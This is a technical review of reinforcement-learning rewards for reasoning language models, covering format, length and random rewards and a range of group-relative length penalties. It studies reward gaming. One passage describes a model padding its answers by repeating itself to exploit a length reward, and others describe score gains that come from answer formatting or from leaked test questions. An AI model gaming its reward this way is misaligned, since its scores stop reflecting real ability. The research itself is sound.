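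The lead over correct-answer training is also fragile. When Xin and colleagues trained on MATH, the model trained on format and length beat the one trained on correct answers by an average of 3.6 points. All of that lead came from solving four more problems on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, and the model answered each one only once. The two models tied on MATH-500, and the one trained on correct answers did better on AMC.

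### Do format and length track correctness?

Xin and colleagues call format and length surrogate signals, meaning they are easy to measure and correlate with correctness. They argue that a valid format is necessary but not sufficient for a right answer. This is true for grading, because the grader has to find the answer before it can mark it. But a solution can be mathematically correct without a boxed answer, so a model can raise its score by learning to use the box, without any change in its mathematics.

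They argue that very short responses skip necessary steps, while very long ones contain redundant text or reach the length limit before finishing. Results at the extremes support this. When the reward peaked at 10% of the maximum length, responses kept shrinking and accuracy fell after an early rise. With no penalty for long responses, they soon reached the limit. Between these extremes, the target length made little difference, with peaks at 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the maximum giving average accuracy between 55.4% and 57.4%. The length reward seems to work mainly by keeping responses from becoming very short or very long, and there is little sign that it identifies a length at which answers tend to be right.

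Xin and colleagues also argue that the extra length reflects deeper thinking, because words associated with reflection became more common, especially on hard problems. Their list of these words includes "wait" and "verify", but also "since" and "step", which appear in almost any long solution. They acknowledge that the model sometimes exploited the length reward by repeating itself. In one example, two dog walkers have 16 and 12 dogs, and the ratio of their pay would be the same whether the first gained 4x dogs or x dogs moved from the second to the first. The model wrongly assumed that the ratio stays at 4 to 3 and found x = 0, which the question rules out (the answer is 5). It then lengthened the response by solving the same equation again "step by step", but never checked the assumption that caused the error.

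### Random and wrong rewards also work on Qwen

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained the same Qwen model on DeepScaleR for 300 steps, once with each of several rewards. Rewarding correct answers raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding only answers that matched a chosen wrong answer raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding each response on a coin flip by 21.4. Rewarding any response with a non-empty answer box raised it by 13.8 points. With this last reward, the score reached 71.4% by step 150 but fell to 63.2% by the end, so longer training on format alone may lose some of the gain.

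A coin-flip reward carries no information about correctness, format or length. The same rewards usually did little for Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues therefore looked for an existing ability of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that almost any training might strengthen. In 65% of its answers to MATH-500, the model wrote Python code and predicted its output, since it couldn't run the code. These answers were right much more often than the rest. With most of the rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps, the same period in which Xin and colleagues saw most of their gain.

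Two further experiments suggest that the code caused part of the improvement. Making the untrained model begin its responses with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points. The format reward stopped helping once Shao and colleagues gave it only to responses without Python. So some of this model's apparent format learning may be a switch to a better problem-solving method.

Researchers still disagree about why random rewards work. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% of the current probability, a token at 50% can rise only to 60%. A token at 85% would be allowed to rise to 102%, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the limit never restricts its increases. Random rewards would then tend to strengthen whatever the model already does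 most often. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that this bias is too small to explain the gains and found similar gains in some Llama models. Clipping does not explain the format-length result either, because Xin and colleagues switched it off and still reached 55.0%.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes Qwen's gains without accurate rewards to leaked test questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards improved Qwen steadily. But leaked questions can't be the main reason for the gains from rewarding format and length. On three tests that Wu and colleagues found largely free of leakage, the average score rose from 5.2% to 18.8% with rewards for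 format and length, 14.6% with rewards for format alone, and 16.3% with rewards for correct answers.

The most recent evidence also goes against leakage as a full explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested saved versions of OLMo-2-7B on synthetic problems. Random rewards did little until the model entered mid-training, a late stage of pre-training on selected, task-focused text. They then took one version from just before that stage and one from just after its start, and trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards. On one set of responses, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. What a model has learned before reinforcement learning therefore affects how much it improves, even when the rewards are random.

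### Readable answers or better mathematics

Xin and colleagues' figures can be used to roughly separate the effects of format and mathematics. In a separate test on MATH-500, they sampled answers with some randomness instead of always taking the most likely token. This change alone raised the untrained model's score from 50.8% to 61.7% and reduced the gain from format-only training from 21.8 points to 8.4. The last column below assumes that an answer without a valid format counts as wrong.

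| Training | Valid format | Right answers | Right answers among those with a valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 61.7% | 70.7% |
| Format only | 96.3% | 70.1% | 72.8% |
| Correct answers | 95.0% | 74.0% | 77.9% |

If the accuracy of validly formatted answers had stayed at 70.7%, better formatting would have produced 6.4 of the 8.4 points gained from format-only training and 5.4 of the 12.3 gained from correct-answer training. Correct-answer training therefore seems to have improved the mathematics more than format-only training did. Xin and colleagues also trained the model to imitate its own validly formatted responses, right or wrong, and it scored 71.3%, about the same as with the format reward.

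Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, measured format learning separately from gains in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their strict grader accepted only a number after a required marker, while their lenient grader used the last number in the response if no number followed the marker. After 100 steps of training that rewarded correct answers in the required format, the strict score of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 11.1% to 75.4%, but its lenient score rose by only 4.6 points. OLMo-2-7B gained 19.8 points on the strict score and 4.1 on the lenient one, so format learning is not limited to Qwen.

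The habit can also be hard to undo. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to box its answers, then asked it to use the marker instead. Before training, the model had used the marker in 95% of responses to this request. After training, that share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs, and nearly all the responses without the marker used a box.

Learning the format explains less of the gain from reinforcement learning when a model already follows the required layout. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. On multiple-choice tests in other subjects, 82% of the gain in four pairs of models disappeared when one program read answers whether or not they were boxed. Almost none of the gain disappeared on MATH-500 and GSM8K, because the models had boxed nearly all their readable answers before training.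 Training may still improve presentation in other ways. Xin and colleagues found that their model often wrote one box after another before training, but stopped within 15 steps.

Their claim that training mostly brings out existing knowledge has better support. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 94.0% of MATH-500 problems in at least one of 64 attempts, and no reward raised this above 94.4%. On AIME 2024, however, training on correct answers raised the number solved from 19 to 22 of 30, while training on format and length raised it to 20. Xin and colleagues also compared their rewards over only about 100 steps, and training on correct answers may need longer to show its benefit. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that formatting changed first in a small Qwen model. A further 2,000 steps on correct answers then raised its accuracy,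 ignoring format, from 30.0% to 40.8%.

### What a control on another model family would show

Training on format and length also helped the Llama and Mistral models, which is evidence that the benefit is not limited to Qwen. But both models had received extra training in mathematics, and the Llama model had also gone through mid-training, the stage at which Mao and colleagues found that random rewards begin to work. Xin and colleagues did not train either model on random rewards, so their results do not show whether the gains depended on format and length or whether almost any reward would have produced them.

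A better control experiment would use a model that random rewards don't improve, such as the plain Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that Shao and colleagues tested. It would compare correct-answer, format-only, format-length and random rewards on new problems, with both a strict and a lenient grader. If format and length rewards raised only the strict score, the model would have learned how to present its answers. If they also raised the lenient score while random rewards did not, they would partly substitute for correct answers. If neither score rose, the gains on Qwen would probably depend on what Qwen had learned before reinforcement learning.

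## Length penalties measured against other answers to the same question

Xin and colleagues set one target length for every question, so a line of arithmetic had the same target as an olympiad problem. Many developers instead compare each answer's length with the lengths of the other answers to the same question, which GRPO has to sample anyway. A 3,000-token answer can then count as long for an easy question and short for a hard one.

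### Kimi k1.5 and the cost of penalizing wrong answers

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used such a comparison to train Kimi k1.5, a model from January 2025. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You’re Right*, describe the formula, which places each answer on a scale between the shortest and longest answers in its group:

λ_i = 0.5 − (ℓ_i − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)

Here ℓ_i is the length of answer i in tokens, and λ_i is 0.5 for the shortest answer and −0.5 for the longest. Training adds λ_i to the reward of a right answer, usually after multiplying it by a coefficient. For a wrong answer, it adds λ_i only when λ_i is negative, so being short never raises a wrong answer's reward.

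A short wrong answer can still gain relative to its group. Suppose all four answers to a hard question are wrong, with lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens. With a coefficient of 1, their rewards are 0, 0, −0.25 and −0.5, and GRPO turns these into advantages of +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. The group would have no effect on training without the length term, but with it, training makes short wrong answers more likely on questions the model has not yet learned to solve.

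Yuan and colleagues used this reward from the start of training on logic puzzles, with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model. Answers quickly became very short, and accuracy became unstable or fell. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, also saw training collapse with the Kimi formula and attributed the collapse to the formula's lack of a correctness gate.

Moonshot applied the reward only after ordinary reinforcement learning, because using it early could harm training. When Yuan and colleagues followed that order, average accuracy on the puzzles rose from 79% to 82%, while the final length fell from 2,632 tokens to 763. The formula can therefore work on a model that already solves most of its training questions, because few of its groups of answers will contain only wrong ones.

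### A bounded penalty for right answers only

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, applied the penalty only to right answers. Their reward is

R = correct × (1 − α × sigmoid(z)), where z = (ℓ − mean length) / (standard deviation of length)

The term "correct" is 1 or 0. The mean and standard deviation cover only the right answers to the same question. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The coefficient α sets the strength of the penalty.

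| Length of a right answer | z | Reward with α = 0.1 | Reward with α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations short | −2 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| One standard deviation short | −1 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| One standard deviation long | +1 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Two standard deviations long | +2 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

With α = 0.4, a correct answer of any length receives a reward above 0.6, whereas a fixed penalty per token can cancel the whole reward.

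Measuring length against the group also changes which policy earns the most reward. If the lengths are spread evenly around their mean, right answers earn 0.8 on average, whether they average 1,000 tokens or 3,000. A policy that gets every question right in 3,000 tokens then earns 0.80, and one that gets 80% right in 1,000 tokens earns 0.64. The fixed penalty in the earlier example gave the less accurate policy the higher reward. But with a relative penalty, training keeps reinforcing shorter right answers more strongly, however short they become, as long as some are shorter than others.

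Arora and Zanette proved that the best policy under their reward still gets every question right. The proof assumes that the model can learn any distribution over answers separately for each question, and that each question has at least one right answer available. A real network uses the same parameters for every question, so training it to stop early on easy questions can also make it stop early on hard ones.

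They trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, for 100 steps on 3,200 problems. With α = 0.1, the larger model's answers to MATH-500 problems shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by one percentage point. With α = 0.2, answers were 77% shorter on GSM8K than after the same training without a penalty, but only 22% shorter on AIME 2024. With α = 0.4, answers shortened very quickly and accuracy fell further than at any lower setting. The penalty did not cause all of the reduction from the original models, since answers also became shorter when α was zero.

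### How normalization magnifies a small penalty

GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, but Arora and Zanette did not. The reason is clearest when every answer in a group is right, so the table below uses four right answers and compares α = 0.4 with a penalty one hundredth as strong.

| Length in tokens | Reward minus mean, α = 0.4 | Reward minus mean, α = 0.004 | After dividing, either α |
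|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.117 | +0.0012 | +1.32 |
| 2,000 | +0.044 | +0.0004 | +0.50 |
| 3,000 | −0.044 | −0.0004 | −0.50 |
| 4,000 | −0.117 | −0.0012 | −1.32 |

Dividing by the standard deviation removes α from the result, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the penalty. Without this division, the weaker penalty would have one hundredth of the effect of the stronger one. Arora and Zanette consider the general case of rewards spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so the shortest answer gets an advantage of (α/2) / (α/√12) = √3, or about 1.73, for any α above zero.

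Half of the right answers in the table also get negative advantages, so training makes them less likely. Li, Lou and colleagues showed that no choice of α prevents right answers from getting negative advantages when every answer is right, because advantages in a group must average to zero. One wrong answer in the group prevents most of the magnification, because the difference in reward between right and wrong answers then accounts for most of the standard deviation.

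When Arora and Zanette restored the division, both length and accuracy fell sharply during training. Adding their reward to standard GRPO software therefore penalizes length much more strongly than the formula alone would, especially on easy questions.

### Early collapse

Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B with the same reward, setting α to 0.2 and keeping GRPO's division. Accuracy began to fall after about 40 steps. The collapsed model's answers were about 90% shorter than at the start, and its average accuracy on five tests had dropped from 81.9% to 68.5%. It lost less than a point on the easier GSM8K, where it now used 250 tokens per answer, but its score on the harder AIME 2024 fell from 74.1% to 32.1%.

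Dai and colleagues argue that the penalty shortened reasoning on questions the model could not yet answer reliably. In their variant, GRPO-λ, the training program ranks the groups in each batch by their share of correct answers. It applies the penalty only to the top 20% and gives the other groups a plain reward of 1 or 0. Training stayed stable for 100 steps. Average accuracy rose to 83.4%, compared with 82.3% for GRPO without a penalty, and answers were 47% shorter than the original model's.

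Magnification in groups with only right answers probably did not start this collapse. Dai and colleagues chose questions that the model had answered correctly in two to six of eight attempts. Even at a 75% success rate, the top of that range, all 16 answers in a group would be right only about 1% of the time. GRPO-λ also keeps the penalty in the groups where magnification would be strongest. But it removes the penalty from 80% of groups, which would weaken the penalty's overall effect no matter which groups were chosen. A run that applied the penalty to a random fifth of the groups would have shown whether difficulty mattered.

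Yuan and colleagues set three conditions on the length penalty to prevent the collapse they had seen with the Kimi formula. They penalized only correct answers, only when an answer was longer than the shortest correct one by more than a set margin, and only while accuracy on the current batch was close to its highest value so far. For the logic puzzles, the margin was 200 tokens and accuracy had to be within 5 points of its highest value.

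This method reached 93% on the puzzles, 14 points more than training without a length term, with final answers of 535 tokens instead of 2,632. The gain in accuracy did not extend to mathematics. In three other training setups, average scores stayed within two points of the runs without a length term, while final answers became 20% to 45% shorter. Because the penalty acts during the main training run, it also reduces the number of tokens the developer must generate for training, which Moonshot's later stage cannot do.

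### Multiplying the reward instead of subtracting from it

In mathematics, a program can gate a penalty by checking whether the answer is right. A chat response usually gets a score from another model, anywhere between bad and excellent, so there is no obvious point at which the gate should open. Li, Lou and colleagues designed Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3) to cover both cases. If R is the original reward, ℓ the answer's length and L the average length in its group, the new reward is

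R / (1 + α × ℓ/L)

They object that an additive penalty gives the same reward for brevity whatever the quality of the response, so the model can compensate for a worse response by making it shorter. The table compares an additive penalty of 0.2 × ℓ/L with GR3 at α = 0.33, for responses 0.5 and 1.5 times the average length.

| Quality score | Additive: short | Additive: long | Gain from being short | GR3: short | GR3: long | Gain from being short |
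|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

GR3 multiplies the length term by the task reward R, so a poor response gains almost nothing by being short. R also scales the length term in the group-normalized advantage, whereas an additive penalty enters with a fixed weight. In the GR3 experiments, every additive penalty tested led to rapid shortening and a lower task reward, while the multiplicative version kept improving.

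When the reward R can only be 1 or 0, multiplying it by a factor S is the same as subtracting 1 − S from right answers only, since wrong answers earn 0 either way. Arora and Zanette's reward already works this way. The case against additive penalties therefore applies only to those that also penalize wrong answers, and GR3's multiplication adds something new only when rewards are continuous. For chat, Li, Lou and colleagues tested the obvious alternative of applying the penalty only above a chosen quality score. With every threshold they tried, the model scored lower than with plain GRPO and its responses were too short.

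They set α in a brief calibration at the start of training, choosing the largest value at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost always has an advantage of at least zero. They also discard groups in which every answer gets the top score, because an answer of average length would have a negative advantage there unless all the answers had the same length. For example, if α = 0.33 and a group has two right answers, one half the average length and the other one and a half times the average, their rewards are 0.86 and 0.67, with a mean of 0.76. An answer of exactly average length would earn 0.75, slightly below that mean.

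The table shows scores and, in brackets, average token counts. The first three rows are for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Arena-Hard-Auto is a chat test in which a language model compares pairs of responses. The responses here are from Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 39.4 (14,032) | 44.7 (12,540) | 46.9 (8,582) |
| MATH-500 | 92.1 (3,994) | 92.1 (5,006) | 94.0 (1,764) |
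| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.7 (11,496) | 42.4 (10,956) | 41.6 (7,504) |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |

GR3 scored slightly lower than GRPO on both programming tests for this model, so the paper's description of it as "lossless" is a little too strong. Even so, it is unusual for answers to get shorter while scores in mathematics and chat improve. The paper suggests that long answers spread the learning signal over many tokens that contribute little, but it does not test this explanation separately.

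For chat, they used α = 0.00133. At that setting, a response twice as long as average loses only about 0.13% more of its reward than an average one, yet the final responses were half as long as GRPO's. Such a small difference can matter only when the quality scores in a group are nearly equal and GRPO magnifies the difference by dividing by the group's standard deviation. This would also explain why responses first grew during chat training and later shrank, since scores tend to cluster near the maximum as the model improves. Normalization, which caused the sharp loss of accuracy in Arora and Zanette's test, may be why such a small α works here.

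### Easy questions, hard questions and two kinds of baseline

Li, Lou and colleagues also criticize how Arora and Zanette standardize length. On an easy question, right answers might average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 5. On a hard one, they might average 8,000 with a standard deviation of 2,000. With α = 0.4, a right answer one standard deviation shorter than average gets a reward of 0.89 on either question, so the model is rewarded as much for saving 5 tokens on the easy question as for saving 2,000 on the hard one. GR3 instead divides by the average length, which, unlike the standard deviation, does not shrink toward zero as the model's answers become more similar in length.

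In Li, Lou and colleagues' comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Arora and Zanette's reward kept AIME 2024 accuracy at the level of plain GRPO, but MATH-500 accuracy fell from 87.2% to 76.0% with α = 0.01 and to 60.5% with α = 0.2. In one example, asked to rotate 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, the model wrote one line of meaningless trigonometry and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i. Li, Lou and colleagues used the standard GRPO advantage, so these runs apparently lacked the safeguard that Arora and Zanette considered critical. The large loss even at α = 0.01 is what one would expect from magnification.

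Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, identify two other faults, in a reward of 1 − γℓ for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. They call one of them dilution of the length baseline. If n of G answers are right and the right ones have an average length of L, a right answer's reward minus the group mean is

(1 − n/G) − γ(ℓ − (n/G) × L)

The formula compares the answer's length with (n/G) × L instead of L. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right (n = 4, G = 16) and those 4 average 4,000 tokens (L). The comparison length is 1,000 tokens, so a right answer of average length is penalized for 3,000 extra tokens. With a penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, its advantage falls from 0.75 to 0.45.

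This weakens the reinforcement for being right at all, but it does not distort the comparison between right answers, because they all lose the same 0.3. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels much of the effect. If all four right answers have 4,000 tokens, the standard deviation falls in the same proportion as the gap between their reward and the group's mean, so their advantage is 1.73 with or without the penalty. Dilution is therefore mainly a problem for methods that omit the division to avoid magnification, such as Arora and Zanette's.

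The other fault Peng and colleagues identify is that the penalty does not match the difficulty of the question. With the same penalty per token, a right answer of 10,000 tokens to a hard question gets no reward, while saving 500 tokens on an easy one adds only 0.05. A penalty low enough for hard questions has little effect on easy ones.

Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA) calculates separate advantages for correctness and length. It compares the length of a right answer only with other right answers and multiplies the result by the share of right answers in the group. If 2 of 8 answers are right, the length term has a quarter of its full strength. Wrong answers have no length term. The table gives accuracy, with average tokens in brackets, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

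| Training | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length term | 85.1% (1,921) | 25.0% (11,202) | 68.1% (6,061) |
| GRPO with a linear penalty | 76.1% (421) | 23.3% (10,160) | 64.6% (4,747) |
| DDCA | 85.0% (1,211) | 26.5% (9,616) | 68.5% (4,908) |

DDCA clearly does better than the linear penalty, but the results don't fit the diagnosis well. If a fixed penalty mainly suppressed reasoning on hard problems, the score should have fallen most on AIME. Instead, the linear penalty lowered the score by 9 points on GSM8K, the easiest test, and by less than 2 on AIME. A second model showed the same pattern. Magnification in groups where every answer is right would explain this better than either fault.

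Peng and colleagues also tested DDCA with each of its parts removed in turn. Without the scaling by difficulty, AIME 2025 accuracy fell from 26.5% to 21.9%, which supports that part of the design, although the test has only 30 problems. When they compared lengths across the whole group instead of only among right answers, accuracy changed by about a point or less and answers became longer. They conclude that dilution weakens the pressure to be brief, but in their derivation, dilution penalizes right answers too much.

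### A penalty that adjusts itself

The methods so far need a coefficient that the developer chooses in advance, although a suitable value may change as the model learns. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, change the coefficient during training. The developer sets a target length T, and the reward for an answer of length ℓ is

r − λ × max(0, ℓ/T − 1)

where r is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The program limits the result to the range from −1 to 1. After each step, it updates the coefficient by

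new λ = old λ + step size × average of (ℓ/T − 1)

and keeps it between 0 and 1. When answers are longer than the target on average, λ rises, and when they are shorter, it falls. The rule comes from a standard method for maximizing one quantity, here the task reward, while keeping another, here average length, within a limit.

The standard method would subtract λ(ℓ/T − 1) even for short answers, which would give an answer of almost no tokens a bonus of nearly λ. Li, Ma and colleagues remove that bonus by taking the maximum with zero. The lower limit of −1 also restricts the length penalty to right answers, because a wrong answer already has the lowest possible reward. Right answers are less protected from the penalty than under Arora and Zanette's formula. If λ reaches 1, a right answer three times as long as the target earns −1, the same as a wrong one.

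They compared the adjusting coefficient with a fixed one. The figures below are averages over four mathematics tests, with tokens in brackets.

| Model and target | Before training | Fixed λ | Adjusting λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled 1.5B, 4,000 tokens | 33.1% (15,727) | 31.5% (6,635) | 33.9% (5,873) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 12,000 tokens | 75.5% (19,553) | 73.5% (15,953) | 74.6% (14,428) |
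| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 8,000 tokens | 75.5% (19,553) | 69.9% (12,072) | 70.1% (12,042) |

The adjusting penalty produced shorter and more accurate answers at the first two targets. At 8,000 tokens, both versions lost more than 5 points. Adjusting λ lets researchers choose a target instead of searching for a good coefficient, but the method cannot detect when the target is too low for the model's problems.

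### Penalties on single steps and tokens

All these penalties apply equally to every token in a long answer. Some researchers have tried instead to penalize the parts that seem unnecessary.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the chain of thought into steps of roughly equal length and measures how much probability the model gives to the known correct answer after each step. A step's gain, g_k, is the change in log-probability from the previous step. A right answer whose length ℓ exceeds M, the median length of the right answers in its group, gets a total penalty of λ(ℓ − M)/M. Each step's share of this penalty is proportional to exp(−g_k/τ), where τ controls how unequal the shares are. With τ = 1 and three steps with gains of 0, 0 and 1, the first two steps each take 42% of the penalty and the last takes 16%.

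Steps that raise the probability further than any earlier step also earn a reward. The step scores affect only right answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way improved its average score on six mathematics, science and programming tests from 42.3% to 46.5%, and its answers became 56% shorter. The comparison does not include the same training with outcome rewards alone, so some of the accuracy gain may come from ordinary reinforcement learning.

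This measure of usefulness can lead to a large penalty for checking a correct answer. In the earlier example of 17 × 24, after writing 340 + 68 = 408, the model already gives 408 a high probability. Dividing 408 by 24 to check the result adds almost nothing to that probability, so the check receives a large share of the penalty. The same check would be very useful if the sum were wrong, but the model has to choose whether to check before it is clear whether the sum is right.

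*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works with single tokens. It uses entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens and is close to zero when one token is nearly certain. In a distilled DeepSeek model's solutions to MATH-500 problems, high-entropy passages often contained words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". Removing the reasoning after the last such passage cut 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%. Removing the last four segments cut 67.4% of the tokens but lowered accuracy by 8.6 points.

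Their method takes the shortest right answer in each group as a reference. In a longer right answer, it lowers the advantage of a token only if the token comes after the reference length and is among the 10% with the highest entropy in that answer:

new advantage = A − β × η × λ(t)

Here A is the ordinary advantage and β is a coefficient, set to 2. The factor η increases with the answer's excess length relative to its group, and λ(t) depends on the token's position. All other tokens, and all tokens in wrong answers, keep their ordinary advantages. Because the penalty comes after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, normalization cannot magnify it.

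A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 74.1% to 75.2% on four mathematics tests while its answers shrank from 4,712 to 2,510 tokens. On four harder or non-mathematical tests, it improved from 45.1% to 47.1% with answers about half as long. On MATH-500, the original model scored 92.7%. Accuracy was 91.7% when Jiang and colleagues penalized high-entropy tokens and 88.5% when they penalized the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The random penalty also produced shorter answers (1,734 tokens against 2,103), so some of the accuracy gap between the two penalties may be due to length rather than the choice of tokens.

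The penalized tokens often begin a check, so the method comes close to penalizing late verification. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that extra reasoning can be redundant or useful, and that the shortest correct answer is not always a fair reference. If that answer was a lucky guess after 200 tokens, the penalty applies to uncertain tokens throughout nearly all of a careful solution. Their results come from two models in the same family.

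### Accuracy at different lengths

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota compared length penalties under matched conditions in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026). They trained three models with different methods and penalty strengths, then plotted accuracy against average length. The methods included Arora and Zanette's reward and ALP, whose penalty, like DDCA's, grows with the share of correct answers in a group. They evaluated all three models on four mathematics tests and one of them also on two programming tests.

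In many cases, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. The clearest example was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024. It scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens under the best ALP setting, but 19.5% with answers of more than 12,000 tokens without a penalty. The pattern was weaker for Qwen3-1.7B, where training without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalized run.

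To explain the peak, Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and found the most common one. Mode accuracy is the share of problems for which the most common answer is right. Mode leakage is the average share of samples that give some other answer. If five of ten samples give the right answer and the other five each give a different wrong one, the most common answer is right, but mode leakage and the accuracy of a single sample are both 50%.

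Models that wrote very short answers had low mode accuracy, meaning that their most common answer to a question was less often correct, and in most settings their samples were also scattered across different answers. Models that wrote very long answers had the highest mode accuracy, but more of their samples differed from the most common answer. Beyond the peak, longer reasoning lost more accuracy through this scatter than it gained through higher mode accuracy.

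Each point in these plots is a separately trained model, and the models with shorter answers usually had a stronger penalty. The peak could therefore reflect the penalty's effect on training as well as the effect of length itself. Three different penalties produced similar curves, so the peak is unlikely to be due to one formula. The best penalty strength varied between methods and models, so Nohara and colleagues had to find it by trying several values. It may also depend on how people use the model. Someone who samples many answers and takes the most common one could do better with a model trained to write longer answers than would be best for a single sample.

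## A hard token limit and the ways it fails

Unlike the length penalties above, a hard token limit has no strength to tune. A right answer within the limit earns 1, and everything else earns 0, including a right answer that is one token too long. (DAPO, the variant of GRPO mentioned earlier, phases its penalty in as an answer nears the limit.)

In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning* (2026), Wu, Xu and colleagues at Tencent and the University of Hong Kong used about 200,000 GPU hours to study this reward. They ran most of their experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which they trained with GRPO on the DeepScaleR problems. An answer earned a point only if it was correct and no longer than the target length of 4,000 tokens, but rollouts could continue to a sampling limit of 16,000.

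Suppose a group has correct answers of 1,000, 3,900 and 4,100 tokens and a wrong answer of 2,000. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, because the 4,100-token answer exceeds the limit. The first two answers therefore get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1. Training reinforces the 1,000-token and 3,900-token answers equally, but it discourages the 4,100-token answer as strongly as the wrong one.

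### Shorter first, then more accurate

Average rollout length quickly fell from about 6,000 tokens to 2,000 and then levelled off. Test accuracy kept changing after that, and in the more stable runs it recovered or improved. Wu and colleagues call the two stages length adaptation and reasoning refinement, and they saw both with three other length rewards.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) explains why length changes first. If unfinished answers earn nothing, then

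average reward = (share of answers that finish) × (accuracy of the finished answers)

In the Skywork run, a 7-billion-parameter model had a limit of 8,000 tokens, and about 40% of its answers hit that limit at first. If 70% of the finished answers were right, the average reward would be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Finishing 90% of answers would raise it to 0.54 even if accuracy among them dropped to 60%. In training, the average reward likewise rose over the first 100 steps, although accuracy among finished answers fell sharply. Part of that fall may have occurred only because the model had begun to finish its answers to harder questions.

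The formula does not explain why Wu and colleagues' model stopped at 2,000 tokens when it could have used 4,000. One likely reason is that lengths vary, so a model that averages 4,000 tokens would often go over. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) saw the same plateau in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a 4,000-token limit, and they attributed it to easy questions. Late in training, all 16 answers earned full marks for nearly 40% of questions. Equal rewards give advantages of zero, so those groups cannot have shortened answers directly, but they do reduce the number of questions that contribute to an update. When Liu, Dong and colleagues replaced every group with equal rewards with a new question, length fell at first and then rose again towards the limit.

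### The best reward depends on the test limit

Wu and colleagues tested each model with limits from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. They trained with truncation, the Kimi k1.5 penalty, and two rewards from *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025). The first, Laser, gives a right answer 1.4 if it is shorter than the target length and 1 otherwise. The second, Laser-D, also gives 0.4 to a wrong answer that reaches the target length, to encourage the model to keep exploring when it has not found the solution.

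With a limit of 2,000 tokens at test time, the model trained with the Kimi penalty did best, because its answers were very short and rarely got cut off. At 32,000 tokens, its accuracy stagnated or collapsed. With Laser, accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell while answers were getting shorter and then recovered, and it also recovered with truncation. A developer who tested only at 2,000 tokens would have picked the reward that most damaged the model's reasoning. On programming problems, the Kimi penalty again led at 2,000 tokens but was about level with the others at higher limits. None of the training questions involved programming, so the tendency to write less carried over from mathematics.

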